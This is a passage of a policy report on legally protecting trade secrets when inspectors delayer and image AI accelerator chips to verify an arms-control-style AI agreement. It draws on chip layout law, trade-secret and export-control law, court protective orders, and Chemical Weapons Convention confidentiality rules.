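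Some chips never reach the market. A company may design accelerators for its own data centres and rent out computing time without selling the chips themselves. Governments also order chips for military or intelligence use, and the circuit may reveal what the equipment can do. A government might refuse to let anyone image such chips, but a state that wanted to break an AI agreement could label its forbidden accelerators as military or intelligence chips too. Inspectors therefore most need access to the chips for which secrecy is a serious concern.

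### Thirty-two terabytes or one bit

The amount of data in a full set of images shows how much more inspectors would collect than they need. Take a large AI die of 800 square millimetres, and suppose that a laboratory images one layer at 5 nanometres per pixel. This puts six or seven pixels across each 32.5-nanometre pitch, which is about the least that would show the wires clearly. A square millimetre is 10^12 square nanometres and each pixel covers 25 square nanometres, so the number of pixels is:

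800 × 10^12 ÷ 25 = 3.2 × 10^13

At one byte per pixel, a single layer takes up about 32 terabytes, and fifteen layers would take up 480. Gehrmann and colleagues mention hundreds of gigabytes for the older and mostly smaller chips in published research.

Time is an even bigger obstacle. At three microseconds per pixel, the speed Rothaug and colleagues used, one microscope would need about three years to image a single layer. The laboratory would need faster equipment, many microscopes or coarser images, or it could image only part of the die. One square millimetre at the same resolution would take about 33 hours per layer and produce 40 gigabytes. Imaging a few small areas would therefore be more practical and less revealing, provided the factory could not predict which areas the inspectors would choose.

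By contrast, a yes-or-no answer to whether the die matches its declaration is one bit, too little to contain a floor plan or a netlist. The 32 terabytes of images are about 2.6 × 10^14 bits. This comparison somewhat overstates the difference, because much of a die is repetitive and the images would compress well. File size is also a poor measure of value, since a cryptographic key may be only 256 bits long.

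Many one-bit answers together could still reveal a secret. If inspectors could ask whether each bit of a 256-bit key is a one, they would have the whole key after 256 questions. The parties would therefore have to agree in advance on what inspectors may ask and how many times.

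## Statutes and court cases on copying a chip layout for analysis

The US Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984 forbids rivals to copy a chip's layout but lets anyone photograph every layer of the chip to study it. Other chip-making countries have since passed similar laws. The exception for analysis would remove one legal obstacle for inspectors, but it does not keep what they learn secret, and it lets analysts use what they learn in their own chips.

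### Why Congress wrote a new law

*The Semiconductor Chip Protection Act* (Kasch, 1993) reports that by 1983 a leading chip could cost $40 million to $50 million to design, while a rival could copy it in three to six months for $50,000 to $100,000. Copyists photographed each layer, etched it away and traced the photographs. The record of a 1979 congressional hearing includes a Soviet memory chip that looks like an exact copy of an Intel design. In 1980 the Japanese company NEC produced a version of an Intel processor that contained two disconnected transistors left over from a last-minute repair at Intel.

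Existing patent and copyright laws were poorly suited to protecting chip layouts. A layout is rarely inventive enough to patent. Copyright does not cover useful objects as such, and in 1977 the Copyright Office refused to register Intel's chips because it could not separate anything artistic in them from their function. When Congress considered extending copyright to chips, publishers and others objected that this would distort established rules such as fair use, which lets people copy a work for purposes like criticism and research.

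The chip companies also disagreed among themselves. Some feared that a ban on copying would outlaw reverse engineering, and a witness from National Semiconductor testified that his company and all its competitors studied each other's chips in great detail. When the industry united behind new bills in 1983, its witnesses still asked Congress to keep reverse engineering legal. Chip companies would therefore find it hard to argue today that taking a product apart to study it is improper in itself.

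### What the Act protects

The Act forms chapter 9 of Title 17 of the U.S. Code. It protects mask works, which are named after the masks that foundries use like stencils to print each layer of a chip. A mask work is a series of related images, "however fixed or encoded", that represent the pattern of material on the chip's layers. A layout file and a complete set of SEM images both seem to meet this definition. A laboratory that delayers a chip and photographs every layer is therefore probably reproducing the mask work, which only the owner may do unless an exception applies. The owner also has the exclusive right to import or distribute chips that contain the mask work.

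Protection begins when the owner registers the mask work with the Copyright Office or first sells the chip, whichever is earlier. It lasts ten years and then runs to the end of that calendar year. An owner who does not apply for registration within two years of the first sale loses the protection.

The Act does not protect ideas, processes or methods of operation, or designs that are commonplace in the industry. It therefore gives the foundry little protection, because the foundry's secrets mostly concern how it makes a layer and what the layer is made of. It protects the designer much more, and the owner of a cell library may also have a claim if the cells are original.

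### Section 906, clause by clause

The exception for analysis is in section 906 of the Code, *Limitation on exclusive rights* (2023). Clause (a)(1) lets a person reproduce a mask work without the owner's permission "solely for the purpose of teaching, analyzing, or evaluating" its concepts and techniques, circuitry, logic flow or organisation of components.

Clause (a)(2) lets the person who did the analysis put the results into an original mask work and distribute chips made from it. *The Conference Report on the Semiconductor Chip Protection Act of 1984*, a memorandum by the U.S. House of Representatives, says the House and Senate had already agreed on this purpose and added the clause to make it explicit. The new layout may partly resemble the old one, as long as it is not substantially identical and took significant work and investment.

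Clause (b) covers chips that the owner of the mask work has made or authorised. Anyone who owns such a chip may use, resell, import or dispose of it, but may reproduce it only under clause (a). A laboratory that has bought one can therefore destroy it without asking the designer.

Raskind (1986), in *Reverse Engineering, Unfair Competition, and Fair Use*, saw the exception as a departure from all earlier intellectual property law. Congress had set no limit on how much an analyst may copy, how similar the second product may look, or how much revenue the first owner may lose. He quotes a lawyer who told the Senate that pirates and legitimate reverse engineers both start by opening the chip, photographing it and etching away its layers, and differ only in what they do with the photographs. Inspectors would start the same way, so a court would have to look at how they used the images.

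According to the House memorandum, courts would apply the exception case by case, as they do with fair use, but should not narrow it by borrowing fair use's stricter limits. The memorandum predicts few hard cases, because genuine reverse engineering usually leaves a "paper trail" of engineering records that a pirate would not have.

### Brooktree v. AMD

Brooktree, a California company, sold chips that produced the colours on high-resolution computer displays. Its competitor AMD had almost 30 times Brooktree's sales, as the trial judge noted in a later ruling, Enright (1990), *Brooktree Corp. v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc*. More than 6,000 copies of a single ten-transistor memory cell filled about 80% of the area of Brooktree's chip.

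The appeal judgment, Newman (1993), *Brooktree Corporation v. Advanced Micro Devices, Inc*, describes how AMD obtained several of Brooktree's chips in April 1986, and one of its engineers opened one and had it photographed. He misread the photographs, concluded that the cell had eight transistors, and spent about six months failing to design an eight-transistor cell. In early 1987, with the project behind schedule, he looked at Brooktree's chip again, and around the same time he switched to ten transistors in Brooktree's arrangement. He admitted that this solved the problem in a week, but denied that the idea came from the chip and credited a job candidate he had interviewed. The candidate did not testify, and an AMD witness said he had died.

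AMD argued that it had done legitimate reverse engineering. It produced records of two and a half years of work costing more than $3 million, and said a pirate would have finished in months. It also pointed to more than fifty differences between the two layouts. In 1990 the jury found against AMD and awarded Brooktree more than $25 million.

The appeals court upheld the verdict. Newman explained that a paper trail is evidence of independent work but does not prove originality. The jury could reasonably have decided that AMD's records documented only failed attempts at the cell, and that AMD copied the cell as soon as it had read the chip correctly. AMD infringed even though it had not copied the other 20% of the chip, because copying an important part is enough.

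The Brooktree case gives chip companies better evidence of harm than the dispute over Samsung's workplace reports, where nobody showed that a disclosure had caused a loss. A witness for Brooktree projected that its prices would have fallen by 10% a year without the infringement, but they fell by 30% in the first year of AMD's competition. If the jury was right, one correct reading of a cell also ended months of failure at AMD, a much larger company. But the award does not show what the layout alone was worth, because it also covered three patents and nobody asked the jury to divide the sum.

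### Altera v. Clear Logic

Altera sold programmable chips, which customers set up with its software for tasks such as running a printer. The software produced a file called a bitstream. Clear Logic asked those customers for their bitstreams and used them to make fixed-function chips that could replace Altera's, usually within a few weeks. Altera sued Clear Logic for copying the layouts of three families of chips and for leading customers to break their software licences. Altera won on every claim and received $30.6 million in damages and $5.4 million in interest. An appeals court upheld the judgment in *Altera Corporation v. Clear Logic, Inc.* (Hug and Rymer, 2005).

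The appeals court read clause (a)(1) to allow an analyst to copy an entire mask work in order to study it. The trial judge had at first told the jury that a competitor could reproduce a mask work only to study the parts that the Act does not protect. The appeals court called that instruction wrong but let the verdict stand because the judge's later instructions had stated the law correctly.

Clear Logic also argued that the placement of groups of transistors was only an idea, which nobody can own under the Act. The court agreed that preliminary floor plans and schematics are ideas, but the owner can prevent others from copying the arrangement once it physically exists in the mask work. The Act therefore gives a designer some protection against a rival that reproduces its floor plan, but none against a rival that only learns from it.

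Altera also sued over its software licence, in which customers had agreed to use the software for the "sole purpose" of programming Altera's chips. Customers broke that promise by sending their bitstreams to Clear Logic, and Clear Logic was liable for inducing them to do so. Clear Logic argued that federal copyright law overrode this state-law claim. The court disagreed because the licence restricted how customers used the bitstream, which copyright law does not cover.

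An inspection agency could face the same problem if it persuaded a foundry to hand over a layout file that the customer had supplied only for manufacturing. The customer might accuse the agency of inducing a breach of contract, even though the agency had signed nothing. However, the licence in this case covered software and the files it produced, and the court did not decide whether a contract can stop the buyer of a chip from photographing it under section 906.

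In a short separate opinion, Judge Rymer stressed that the Act does not protect what a chip does. She also suggested that a court-appointed neutral expert would have helped, because the parties' experts disagreed about what the layout design was. Inspectors and a factory could similarly disagree about whether a die matches its declared design, so it would be useful for them to agree on a neutral expert beforehand.

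Few other disputes under the Act have reached the courts, and *A Bridge Between Copyright and Patent Law* (Hsieh, 2018) found none since Altera. Both leading cases were between competitors, so they are weak evidence of how a court would treat an inspector who sells no chips.

### Does plain copying still work?

Kasch offers a technical reason for the shortage of lawsuits. He argues that by the early 1990s advances in manufacturing had made "slavish copying largely impossible". He meant photographing a layout and making a working chip from it without further engineering. A copyist without nearly the same factory process as the original maker would have to adjust the widths and spacing of the shapes to suit its own process, run new simulations, write new tests, and then learn how to make the chip with an acceptable yield. A leading memory chip took 132 process steps in 1983 and more than 450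 by about 1990.

Kasch also doubts some of the original evidence of piracy. At the 1979 hearing, Intel's supporters presented a Toshiba memory chip as a copy of Intel's. Working from photographs, Kasch found that Toshiba's chip was smaller, arranged its transistors differently and apparently used a more advanced process. It also appeared a year and a half after Intel's, which was long enough for real engineering work. He concludes that Toshiba had probably done legitimate reverse engineering. Chip companies may therefore have exaggerated the danger of piracy when they appealed to Congress.

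Kasch's argument implies that a rival could not get working chips just by sending images of a TSMC die to another foundry. But he warned that plain copying could return as manufacturing processes became more alike and software automated more of the design work.

Software now makes it easier for a rival to copy what a chip does without copying its layout, and the Act gives designers the least help against this kind of copying. The AI systems described in the previous section turn a netlist into readable code, although so far only for small circuits. Ordinary design software can then turn that code into a new layout for a different foundry. The rival's chip would do the same thing as the first chip, but its layout could look quite different and might well count as original under clause (a)(2).

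Goldberg, in *Semiconductor Chip Protection as a Case Study*, made a similar complaint in the early 1990s. Specialist companies were already selling layouts and cross-sections of a chip for $10,000 to $30,000, and could also supply the paper trail. A rival could then use software to vary the design slightly. Goldberg reports that many in the industry thought the exception "swallows the rule". He may have overstated how safe such a rival would be, since AMD lost despite its records. But a company that changed the layout more thoroughly would be in a stronger position than AMD.

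### Layout laws in other countries

Countries tried to agree on common rules in the Washington Treaty of 1989. According to Goldberg, no major chip-producing country could support it. The United States objected, among other things, that the term of protection was too short and that governments could grant compulsory licences too freely. The treaty never came into force.

Most of the treaty's rules took effect anyway through TRIPS, the intellectual property agreement that binds members of the World Trade Organization. Article 35 adopts the treaty's main provisions except the one on compulsory licences. Article 36 extends the owner's rights to products that contain an unlawfully copied chip. Article 37 protects buyers who did not know that a chip was a copy, though they must pay a royalty on remaining stock once they find out. Article 38 sets a minimum term of ten years.

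One of the adopted provisions, article 6 of the treaty, forbids members to treat copying a layout solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching as unlawful. Members are therefore obliged to have an exception for analysis. The national versions differ in their details:

| Law | Copying it permits | New designs based on the analysis |
|---|---|---|
| United States, section 906 | Solely for teaching, analysis or evaluation | Allowed if original |
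| EU Directive 87/54/EEC, article 5 | For teaching, analysis or evaluation; member states may also allow private, non-commercial copying | Allowed if the new layout itself qualifies for protection |
| Washington Treaty, article 6 (through TRIPS) | For private purposes, or solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching | Allowed if original |
| Japan, Act of 1985, article 12 | Making chips with the layout for analysis or evaluation | The right does not cover layouts that someone else created |
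| South Korea, Act of 1992, article 9 | For education, research, analysis or evaluation, or private non-profit use | Allowed if creative |
| Taiwan, Act of 1995, article 18 | For research, teaching or reverse engineering, to analyse or evaluate the layout | Allowed if original |
| China, Regulations of 2001, article 23 | For private purposes, or solely for evaluation, analysis, research or teaching | Allowed if original |

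The EU exception may give inspectors more freedom because it lacks the word "solely" and covers analysis of the processes in a layout as well as the layout itself. South Korea's exception also covers someone who makes the copy on another person's behalf, which would help an agency that hired an outside laboratory. In Japan, the owner's right covers making chips and dealing in them, so photographing a die may not infringe it even without an exception.

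China's revised layout-design regulations, *集成电路布图设计保护条例* (2026), took effect on 15 October 2026. They replaced the State Council's *Regulations on the Protection of Layout-Designs of Integrated Circuits* (2001), which had been in force since October 2001. The revised text defines reproduction as making the layout again or making a chip that contains it. *China's Revised Circuit Layout Design Regulations Cover Photonic and Quantum Integrated Circuits* (2026), by China IP Law Update, reports that the revision extends to circuits that work with light or quantum effects, lets third parties seek to revoke a registration, and adds punitive damages.

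Xinhua's *China issues revised regulation on protection of IC layout-designs* (2026) reports that one aim of the revision was closer alignment with international treaties. As a member of the World Trade Organization, China is still bound by the TRIPS rule on analysis. But punitive damages raise the risk for anyone whose copying falls outside the exception, so an inspection agency working in China would want written confirmation that the exception covers its imaging.

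### How these laws would apply to inspectors

Destructive inspection fits clause (a)(1) well because inspectors who compare a die with its declared design are evaluating its circuitry and the organisation of its components. After Altera, they could copy every layer to do so. The word "solely" might be a problem if the agency later used the images for another purpose, such as training software to read other companies' chips. Neither Brooktree nor Altera involved such a use. The agency could reduce the risk by recording why it made each set of images and who used them.

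However, the exception only protects inspectors from a claim that they infringed the mask work, and does not entitle them to a chip. Clause (b) helps once somebody has bought a chip, but a factory can refuse to hand over one it has not sold. The factory might even need the designer's permission to hand it over. Under the Act, to "distribute" a chip includes lending or otherwise transferring it, so a foundry that gave inspectors a customer's die could face a claim. Shipping the die to a laboratory in the United States might also count as importing it. Similarly, inspectors may be free to copy the layout file for analysis, but they cannot demand it.

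The Act gives the least protection to the chips whose secrets an inspection would expose most. It does not yet protect a chip if the designer has neither sold it nor registered its mask work. Inspectors could photograph such a chip without needing an exception, but a rival that obtained the images could also copy the layout without violating the Act. An AI company that uses its accelerators only in its own data centres could remain in this position indefinitely, since renting out computing time does not put the chips on the market. Congress knew that the Act left chips unprotected before their release and expected state trade-secret law to protect them. The House memorandum quotes an earlier report that called such law "a necessary adjunct to this Act".

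A designer could close part of this gap by registering the mask work before an inspection. Registration would start the ten-year term early, but few AI chips are likely to be valuable for that long. The designer would also have to deposit material that identifies the mask work, but the House memorandum asked the Copyright Office not to require anything that would disclose trade secrets or make piracy easier.

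Even with registration, the Act would not oblige inspectors to keep what they learn secret. It gives owners control over copying layouts and distributing chips. An inspector who knowingly helped a rival clone a chip could be liable for causing the infringement, but one who only described a clever multiplier to the rival's engineers probably would not be, because the Act does not protect ideas.

An owner who wins a case may still recover little compared with its loss. It can claim its actual damages and the infringer's profits, or choose a fixed award of up to $250,000 for each mask work. A non-profit agency would have no profits to surrender, and the owner might struggle to prove how much a leak had cost it.

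Clause (a)(2) is the most serious problem for chip companies, because it lets the person who analysed a chip use the results in a competing product, as long as the new layout is original. An inspector could leave the agency, join a rival and use what they learned from the images without infringing the mask work. An agreement would need its own rules against this, such as a ban on using inspection results in chip design and a waiting period before inspectors may work for a chip company. Trade-secret and contract law may also forbid this use, even though the Act permits it.

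## Trade-secret, contract and public law when an inspection is compulsory

Layout law protects the arrangement of a circuit, but a foundry's most valuable knowledge is how to make one, which it protects mainly as trade secrets. Trade-secret law also covers a designer's unpublished ideas, which layout law lets anyone use. But trade-secret law gives the owner no claim against someone who works out a secret honestly, so a company's protection depends on how inspectors got the chip and what they promised beforehand. Contracts, export controls and national security laws could stop an inspection even if trade-secret law allows it.

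### Reverse engineering and the duty of secrecy

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets owners of trade secrets sue in US federal courts. Its definitions are in the United States Code's *§1839. Definitions* (2021). Almost any technical or business information, including designs and processes, can be a trade secret. The owner must take reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must be valuable because others don't know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Theft, bribery and persuading someone to break a duty of secrecy are improper means, but reverse engineering is not.

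A laboratory that buys an AI accelerator and delayers it therefore does nothing improper. However, the Act forbids people to disclose or use a secret without consent if they learned it under a duty to keep it secret or limit its use. An inspector who promised confidentiality before receiving a die would have such a duty. If that inspector later disclosed a designer's secret multiplier design to a rival, the designer could sue, even though section 906 lets an analyst use the same knowledge in an original layout. An agreement should require this promise from every inspector because it gives companies protection that chip law does not.

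The law also offers some protection against theft of the images. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses*, an archived guide for prosecutors, advises that defendants cannot defend themselves by arguing that they could have discovered the secret through reverse engineering. Someone who stole an inspection archive could not excuse the theft by arguing that the chips were on sale and could have been reverse engineered.

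Taiwan's Supreme Court took a similar view in 2021, according to Chambers' *Trends and Developments*, holding that reverse engineering is not illegitimate in itself but that someone who starts by stealing a competitor's prototype may infringe the competitor's secrets. An unreleased die is much like a prototype, so inspectors would need a clear legal right to take it.

The EU's rule depends more on who takes the product apart. Article 3 of *Directive (EU) 2016/943 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) lets people study or disassemble a product that is available to the public. They may also do so with a product they lawfully possess if they are "free from any legally valid duty to limit the acquisition of the trade secret". For an unreleased chip, inspectors would have to meet the second test.

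An inspector who had promised only to keep the results confidential might satisfy the rule, because that promise limits disclosure, not acquisition. Managed access is harder to fit, because an inspector who agrees to leave half the die unphotographed has accepted a duty to limit what they acquire. The sensible reading is that this duty matters only for secrets in the unphotographed half, but a company might argue that the inspector was not "free" at all.

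A national law authorising the inspection would avoid the argument, because the same article treats acquiring, using or disclosing a secret as lawful to the extent that EU or national law requires or allows it. Under the preamble, public authorities must still respect their duties of confidentiality. But inspectors might be unprotected in a member state that had signed a treaty without writing it into national law. Article 5 also protects people who reveal illegal activity to protect the general public interest. This could help an inspector who reported a forbidden circuit, though probably not one who published images of the rest of the die.

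The directive leaves a government's duties of confidentiality to other laws. Article 39 of the WTO's TRIPS agreement sets such a duty for governments that demand undisclosed test data before approving a medicine or farm chemical containing a new substance. They must protect the data against unfair commercial use, and may disclose it only if this is necessary to protect the public or if they have taken steps to prevent such use. Chip companies have only the article's general protection against dishonest commercial practices. An AI agreement could extend the stricter rule to chips, but it would need a narrower exception, because a government could easily claim that publishing a rival's chip design was necessary to protect the public.

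### Contracts between foundries and designers

Foundries and designers often agree to keep each other's secrets. To design a chip for a particular process, engineers need the foundry's design rules, such as the minimum width and spacing of wires, and they may also use its cell library. The finished layout file reflects this information, so a designer who showed the file to inspectors might disclose the foundry's secrets and break their contract. A foundry that showed inspectors a customer's file might likewise disclose the customer's secrets and break the contract.

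A contract normally binds only the companies that signed it, and courts disagree about whether reverse engineering in breach of a contract is misuse of a trade secret. Fish & Richardson's *IP Law Essentials* describes a Texas case in which a company gave a device to a third party to reverse-engineer, despite a duty to keep the technology confidential. The court let the trade-secret claim proceed. The National Law Review's *Reverse Engineering Software, Without More, Not Trade Secret Misappropriation in California* reports that a court applying California law dismissed such a claim against Code Rebel, which was accused of reverse-engineering software in breach of its licence. The Texas case is closer to an inspection, because a designer or foundry would also be giving a device to someone else to take apart.

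Compulsion could ease this problem. Confidentiality agreements often contain an exception for disclosures required by law. Samsung cited its contracts when the US Commerce Department asked for customer data in 2021, but that request was voluntary. A foundry willing to cooperate might prefer a legal order, because it could show the order to its customers. In the EU, the directive's preamble confirms that legislators may limit contracts that forbid reverse engineering.

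The other party to the contract should still have a chance to object. An agreed order in *VLSI Technology LLC v. Intel Corporation* (2019), a patent case in a Texas federal court, covers layout files and process documents that a litigant holds but another company owns. The litigant need not produce them until it has notified the owner, which then has 15 days to object and ask the court for protection.

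### Export controls and core technologies

The US Export Administration Regulations restrict information as well as goods. They define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use an item, which can include photographs, design files or what someone learns by looking at the item. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States counts as an export. Whether SEM images of an AI chip are controlled would depend on how much they would help someone develop or produce one. A layout file is more likely to be controlled because it is more complete.

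Companies already take the risk of breaching export rules seriously. In *Mediatek Inc. v. NXP Semiconductors N.V* (2022), a California patent case between a Taiwanese and a Dutch chip company, the parties agreed to an order that covers layout files, process recipes and design-rule manuals. To comply with the export regulations, it forbids anyone to take protected material out of the United States or release it to a foreign national, even inside the country. The ban covers all protected material because the lawyers were cautious, so it doesn't show that officials consider every layout file controlled. But a similar rule would exclude most of an international inspection team.

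Taiwan's law is a more serious threat to individual inspectors. Article 3 of the National Security Act covers trade secrets in technologies that the government has listed as critical. People acting for a foreign state, or for an organisation that such a state has set up or effectively controls, may not copy, use or disclose these secrets without authorisation. The ban applies to friendly states as well as hostile ones, so it might cover an inspection agency founded by several governments. Offenders face five to twelve years in prison and fines of NT$5 million to NT$100 million, according to TIPLO's *Legislature approves amendment to National Security Act to protect national core technology* (2022).

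An AI chip may contain technology on Taiwan's list that belongs to both its designer and its foundry. The list includes manufacturing technology for processes below 14 nanometres (Bruyas, *TSMC trade secrets case yields first convictions in Taiwan*, 2026). In December 2024 the government added chip design technology for AI computing (Chambers, *Investing In... 2026*, 2026). The list grew to 42 items in February 2026, and in November Taiwan's science council proposed expanding it to 46 (DIGITIMES, 2026).

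The April 2026 convictions over TSMC's 2-nanometre process were the first under this law. TSMC told the court that its secrets had not gone beyond Tokyo Electron and its Taiwanese subsidiary. The court still held that the main defendant had endangered Taiwan's economic security by creating a risk that the secrets would leak. Inspectors might therefore be liable even if nobody misused their images.

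The offences depend on a lack of authorisation, so TSMC's consent would probably help the inspectors, but a compulsory inspection has to work without it. Keeping the images could also be a crime, because a person acting for a foreign state commits an offence by failing to delete a listed secret after its owner asks. Deletion can be a crime too. Bruyas reports that in the 2-nanometre case, a Tokyo Electron executive received a suspended sentence for destroying evidence by deleting photographs of TSMC's files. An inspection agency would need a legal rule on how long to keep its images, so that its staff did not risk prosecution for keeping or deleting them.

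South Korea's Act on Prevention of Divulgence and Protection of Industrial Technology works more like an export control. A company needs government approval to export a national core technology that the state helped to fund, and must notify the government before exporting any other national core technology. Officials interpreted "national core technology" broadly in the dispute over Samsung's workplace reports. A 2019 amendment then allowed public bodies to disclose information about core technologies only if doing so would not harm national security or the economy. Sending a die or its images abroad could easily raise the same objection.

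### When the government has to pay

Governments can force companies to disclose secrets, but in the United States the government may have to pay for the loss. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984). Pesticide makers had to submit test data to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) before they could sell a product. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its health, safety and environmental data. A 1978 law let the EPA disclose much of this data and use it when considering competitors' applications. Monsanto argued that this took its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

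The Court agreed that a trade secret can be property. Whether the government had taken it depended on what the law promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law promised | Could disclosure be a taking? |
|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Nothing about the confidentiality of test data | No |
| 22 October 1972 to 30 September 1978 | Confidentiality for data marked as trade secrets | Yes |
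| After 30 September 1978 | Only the limited protection in the 1978 law | No |

A criminal law already punished officials who leaked trade secrets without authority, but the Court held that this was not a promise of confidentiality to companies. Chip companies should therefore want an explicit promise in the law that authorises inspections. If the government broke that promise by publishing images of their chips, the companies would have a strong claim to compensation.

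The case is harder if the law warns companies from the start that the government will share images with other governments. The Court allowed disclosure of the newest pesticide data because Monsanto had submitted it voluntarily, knowing the conditions, in return for the right to sell its products. A government could similarly make inspection a condition of a licence to manufacture AI chips. But in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Court refused to apply this reasoning to raisin growers, saying that selling produce was not a special government benefit and contrasting raisins with dangerous pesticides. A government would argue that advanced AI chips are more like pesticides, and it might well win if Congress had found them dangerous enough to limit by treaty. A company that held no such licence would have a better claim if inspectors searched its factory.

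Even a strong claim would not stop the inspection. In Monsanto's case, the lower court had blocked the EPA from using or disclosing the data, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards. Compensation cannot make the information secret again. The ruling also does not help a foundry whose factory and secrets are in Taiwan.

An AI agreement could usefully copy some limits from the pesticide law. That law let the EPA disclose safety data but normally not manufacturing processes, and forbade it to give data to foreign or multinational pesticide companies without the owner's consent. An inspection law could likewise let the inspecting agency report whether a die matched its declaration but forbid it to release circuit images or process measurements.

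### How courts let outsiders read layout files

In patent cases, courts often need one company's experts to examine another company's secret designs. TRIPS lets judges order a party to produce evidence under conditions that protect confidential information. If the party refuses without good reason, the judge may decide the case on the information available. US courts set the conditions in a protective order. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which covers Silicon Valley, publishes a model called the *Stipulated Protective Order for Litigation Involving Patents*. A guide for judges from WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency, explains that the owner of highly confidential source code makes it available for inspection instead of handing it over.

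The order in VLSI's case against Intel shows what these conditions look like for chips. It covers layout files, netlists and process recipes, with these main terms:

- Only outside lawyers, approved outside experts and the courts and their staff normally have access. Experts may not work for either party or a competitor, or expect to do so.
- A party must give the owner each expert's name, CV and employers and clients from the past four years. The owner has seven business days to object, and if it then asks the court to decide, the expert must wait for the ruling.
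- Reviewers read the files on computers with no network connection at the offices of the owner's lawyers. They must show US government photo identification. Process recipes are on a separate computer.
- Reviewers may not use cameras or phones in the room. In the recipe room, they may not even bring loose paper that would fit a printer.
- Reviewers may print only limited excerpts. For design files, the order presumes that more than 60 consecutive pages is too much. An expert's report may quote at most 25 consecutive lines.
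- The reviewing side keeps a log of who saw the material, when and where.
- Nobody may use the material for anything except the related lawsuits.
- People who see technical secrets may not help write patent claims in listed areas of chip technology until a year after the case ends.

The parties did not expect to exchange process recipes in this case, so the order does not show that the stricter recipe rules work. If they did exchange recipes, they would ask the court to add a "development bar" on the experts who saw them. An inspection agency would need such a bar from the start, because a ban on writing patents does not stop an expert from designing chips, and limits on printing do not stop anyone from remembering a circuit. The two-year ban in MediaTek's case also covers only patent work.

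The order also protects the reviewers' privacy. The owner may watch them to enforce the rules, but may not record what they type or read their notes on the laptop provided for process recipes. Inspectors would need similar privacy, since a factory that knew which circuits they were checking could put a forbidden change elsewhere.

Court orders rely on a judge who can punish the parties and has jurisdiction over the experts, and an international inspection may have no such judge. The Texas court's identification rule alone would exclude most foreign inspectors. Some companies also leave their most sensitive files out of the case. In lawsuits between Philips and Intel, an order published by Docket Alarm provides that nobody will request or produce layout files, process flows or recipes. Inspectors could accept the same limit on recipes, but without the layout file they would need another way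 to compare a die with its declared design.

### What a treaty and its implementing law would have to add

A treaty binds the states that join it, but in many countries it does not change contracts or criminal law until the legislature passes a law to implement it. That law would need to let inspectors choose and take unsold dies, and to protect cooperating companies from claims by their contract partners. It would also have to treat the inspectors' work as authorised under export-control and core-technology laws. Otherwise a factory manager might have to break the treaty or risk prison. The authorisation should cover only what the inspection requires, so that an inspector who copied unrelated files could still be prosecuted.

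Each inspector would need a personal duty of secrecy that continued after they left the agency, and a ban on chip-design work for some years. National laws on official secrets may not bind foreign inspectors. Taiwan's Trade Secrets Act, as published by its Ministry of Economic Affairs, forbids government employees to misuse secrets they learn on duty, but a foreign inspector is not a Taiwanese government employee. Staff of international organisations also usually have immunity from lawsuits over their official work, so the agency would have to promise to waive that immunity after a leak or pay the company itself. Each state would also need to make it a crime for its nationals to leak inspection secrets anywhere in the world.

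The treaty should also specify who pays if a secret leaks and how to value the loss, as the US law on chemical weapons inspections does for some claims. Without such rules, a company might have to prove in a foreign court both that its secret had leaked and that the inspectors were the source.

Disputes over access would need faster decisions than a court order provides. Under the Texas order, objecting to an expert can take 15 business days before a judge starts to consider the matter. In those three weeks, a factory could replace the chips that inspectors wanted to sample. Inspectors should therefore be able to seal the chosen dies immediately and leave them unopened until a neutral expert decides what the inspectors may image.

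The treaty could also forbid states from ordering their own inspectors to hand over the images, but a company would be unlikely to win a case against a foreign government, and the inspector might be afraid to refuse. Legal penalties therefore work best against individuals and competitors.

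## Chemical weapons inspections: analysis software that shows only listed substances

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest working precedent for taking chips apart under secrecy limits. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants and can analyse a sample of a company's product with software that shows them only the restricted substances they are testing for.

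The treaty lists chemicals in three schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most dangerous, such as nerve agents. Schedule 2 includes their direct ingredients, and Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry also makes in large quantities. In 2024 the OPCW carried out 229 inspections, 200 of them at industrial sites, according to its annual report (OPCW, 2025). More than two-thirds of the industrial inspections were at plants that make organic chemicals not on any schedule. The UK wants to restore the number of industry inspections to 241, according to its *Statement to the 111th Session of the Executive Council of the OPCW* (2026).

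Inspectors take samples on only a small share of these visits. An OPCW Laboratory poster from about 2014 seems to put the number of sampling missions at eight to ten a year. On most visits, inspectors look around the plant and check its records.

### Why chemical companies feared for their secrets

While governments were still negotiating the treaty, Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported a widely shared view that the treaty could put more confidential information at risk than any earlier arms control agreement. Nuclear inspectors had to account for only three materials (plutonium, thorium and uranium), all of them radioactive and so easier to detect. Chemical inspectors would need sophisticated equipment that could detect a very large number of substances, and this equipment could also identify a company's own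 ingredients.

A sample can reveal how a company makes its product as well as what is in it. The OPCW's *Chemical Forensics* (2026), an expert group's report on investigating chemical attacks, says that laboratories can study impurities to work out how someone made a substance and from which ingredients, and may be able to tell whether two samples are related. If inspectors used these methods on a commercial product, they might learn the manufacturing route, much as a cross-section of a die shows a foundry's materials and layer thicknesses.

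The main Western industry associations supported the treaty in principle but insisted on protection for their secrets. They met the negotiators regularly. Industry strongly backed written agreements for individual plants that would settle in advance what inspectors could see. The European association also wanted to restrict one proposed type of inspection to Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to protect secrets.

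Governments worried about military secrets too, and several held trial inspections to find out how serious the problem was. After four trials at military sites, the UK concluded that inspectors could do their job even where it stored nuclear weapons, if they chose at random which parts of the site to enter. Managed access came out of this effort to make compulsory inspections acceptable. Chip companies and governments could hold similar trials with an old chip before they negotiate, so that they have actual images to discuss.

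### The Confidentiality Annex and managed access

The treaty's secrecy rules are in the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*. Inspectors may ask only for information they need, and may not record anything irrelevant they come across. Their reports may contain only facts that bear on compliance. They sign secrecy agreements that last until five years after they leave, and the annex itself forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that. Each state learns at least 30 days in advance which staff will have access to confidential information about activities on its territory.

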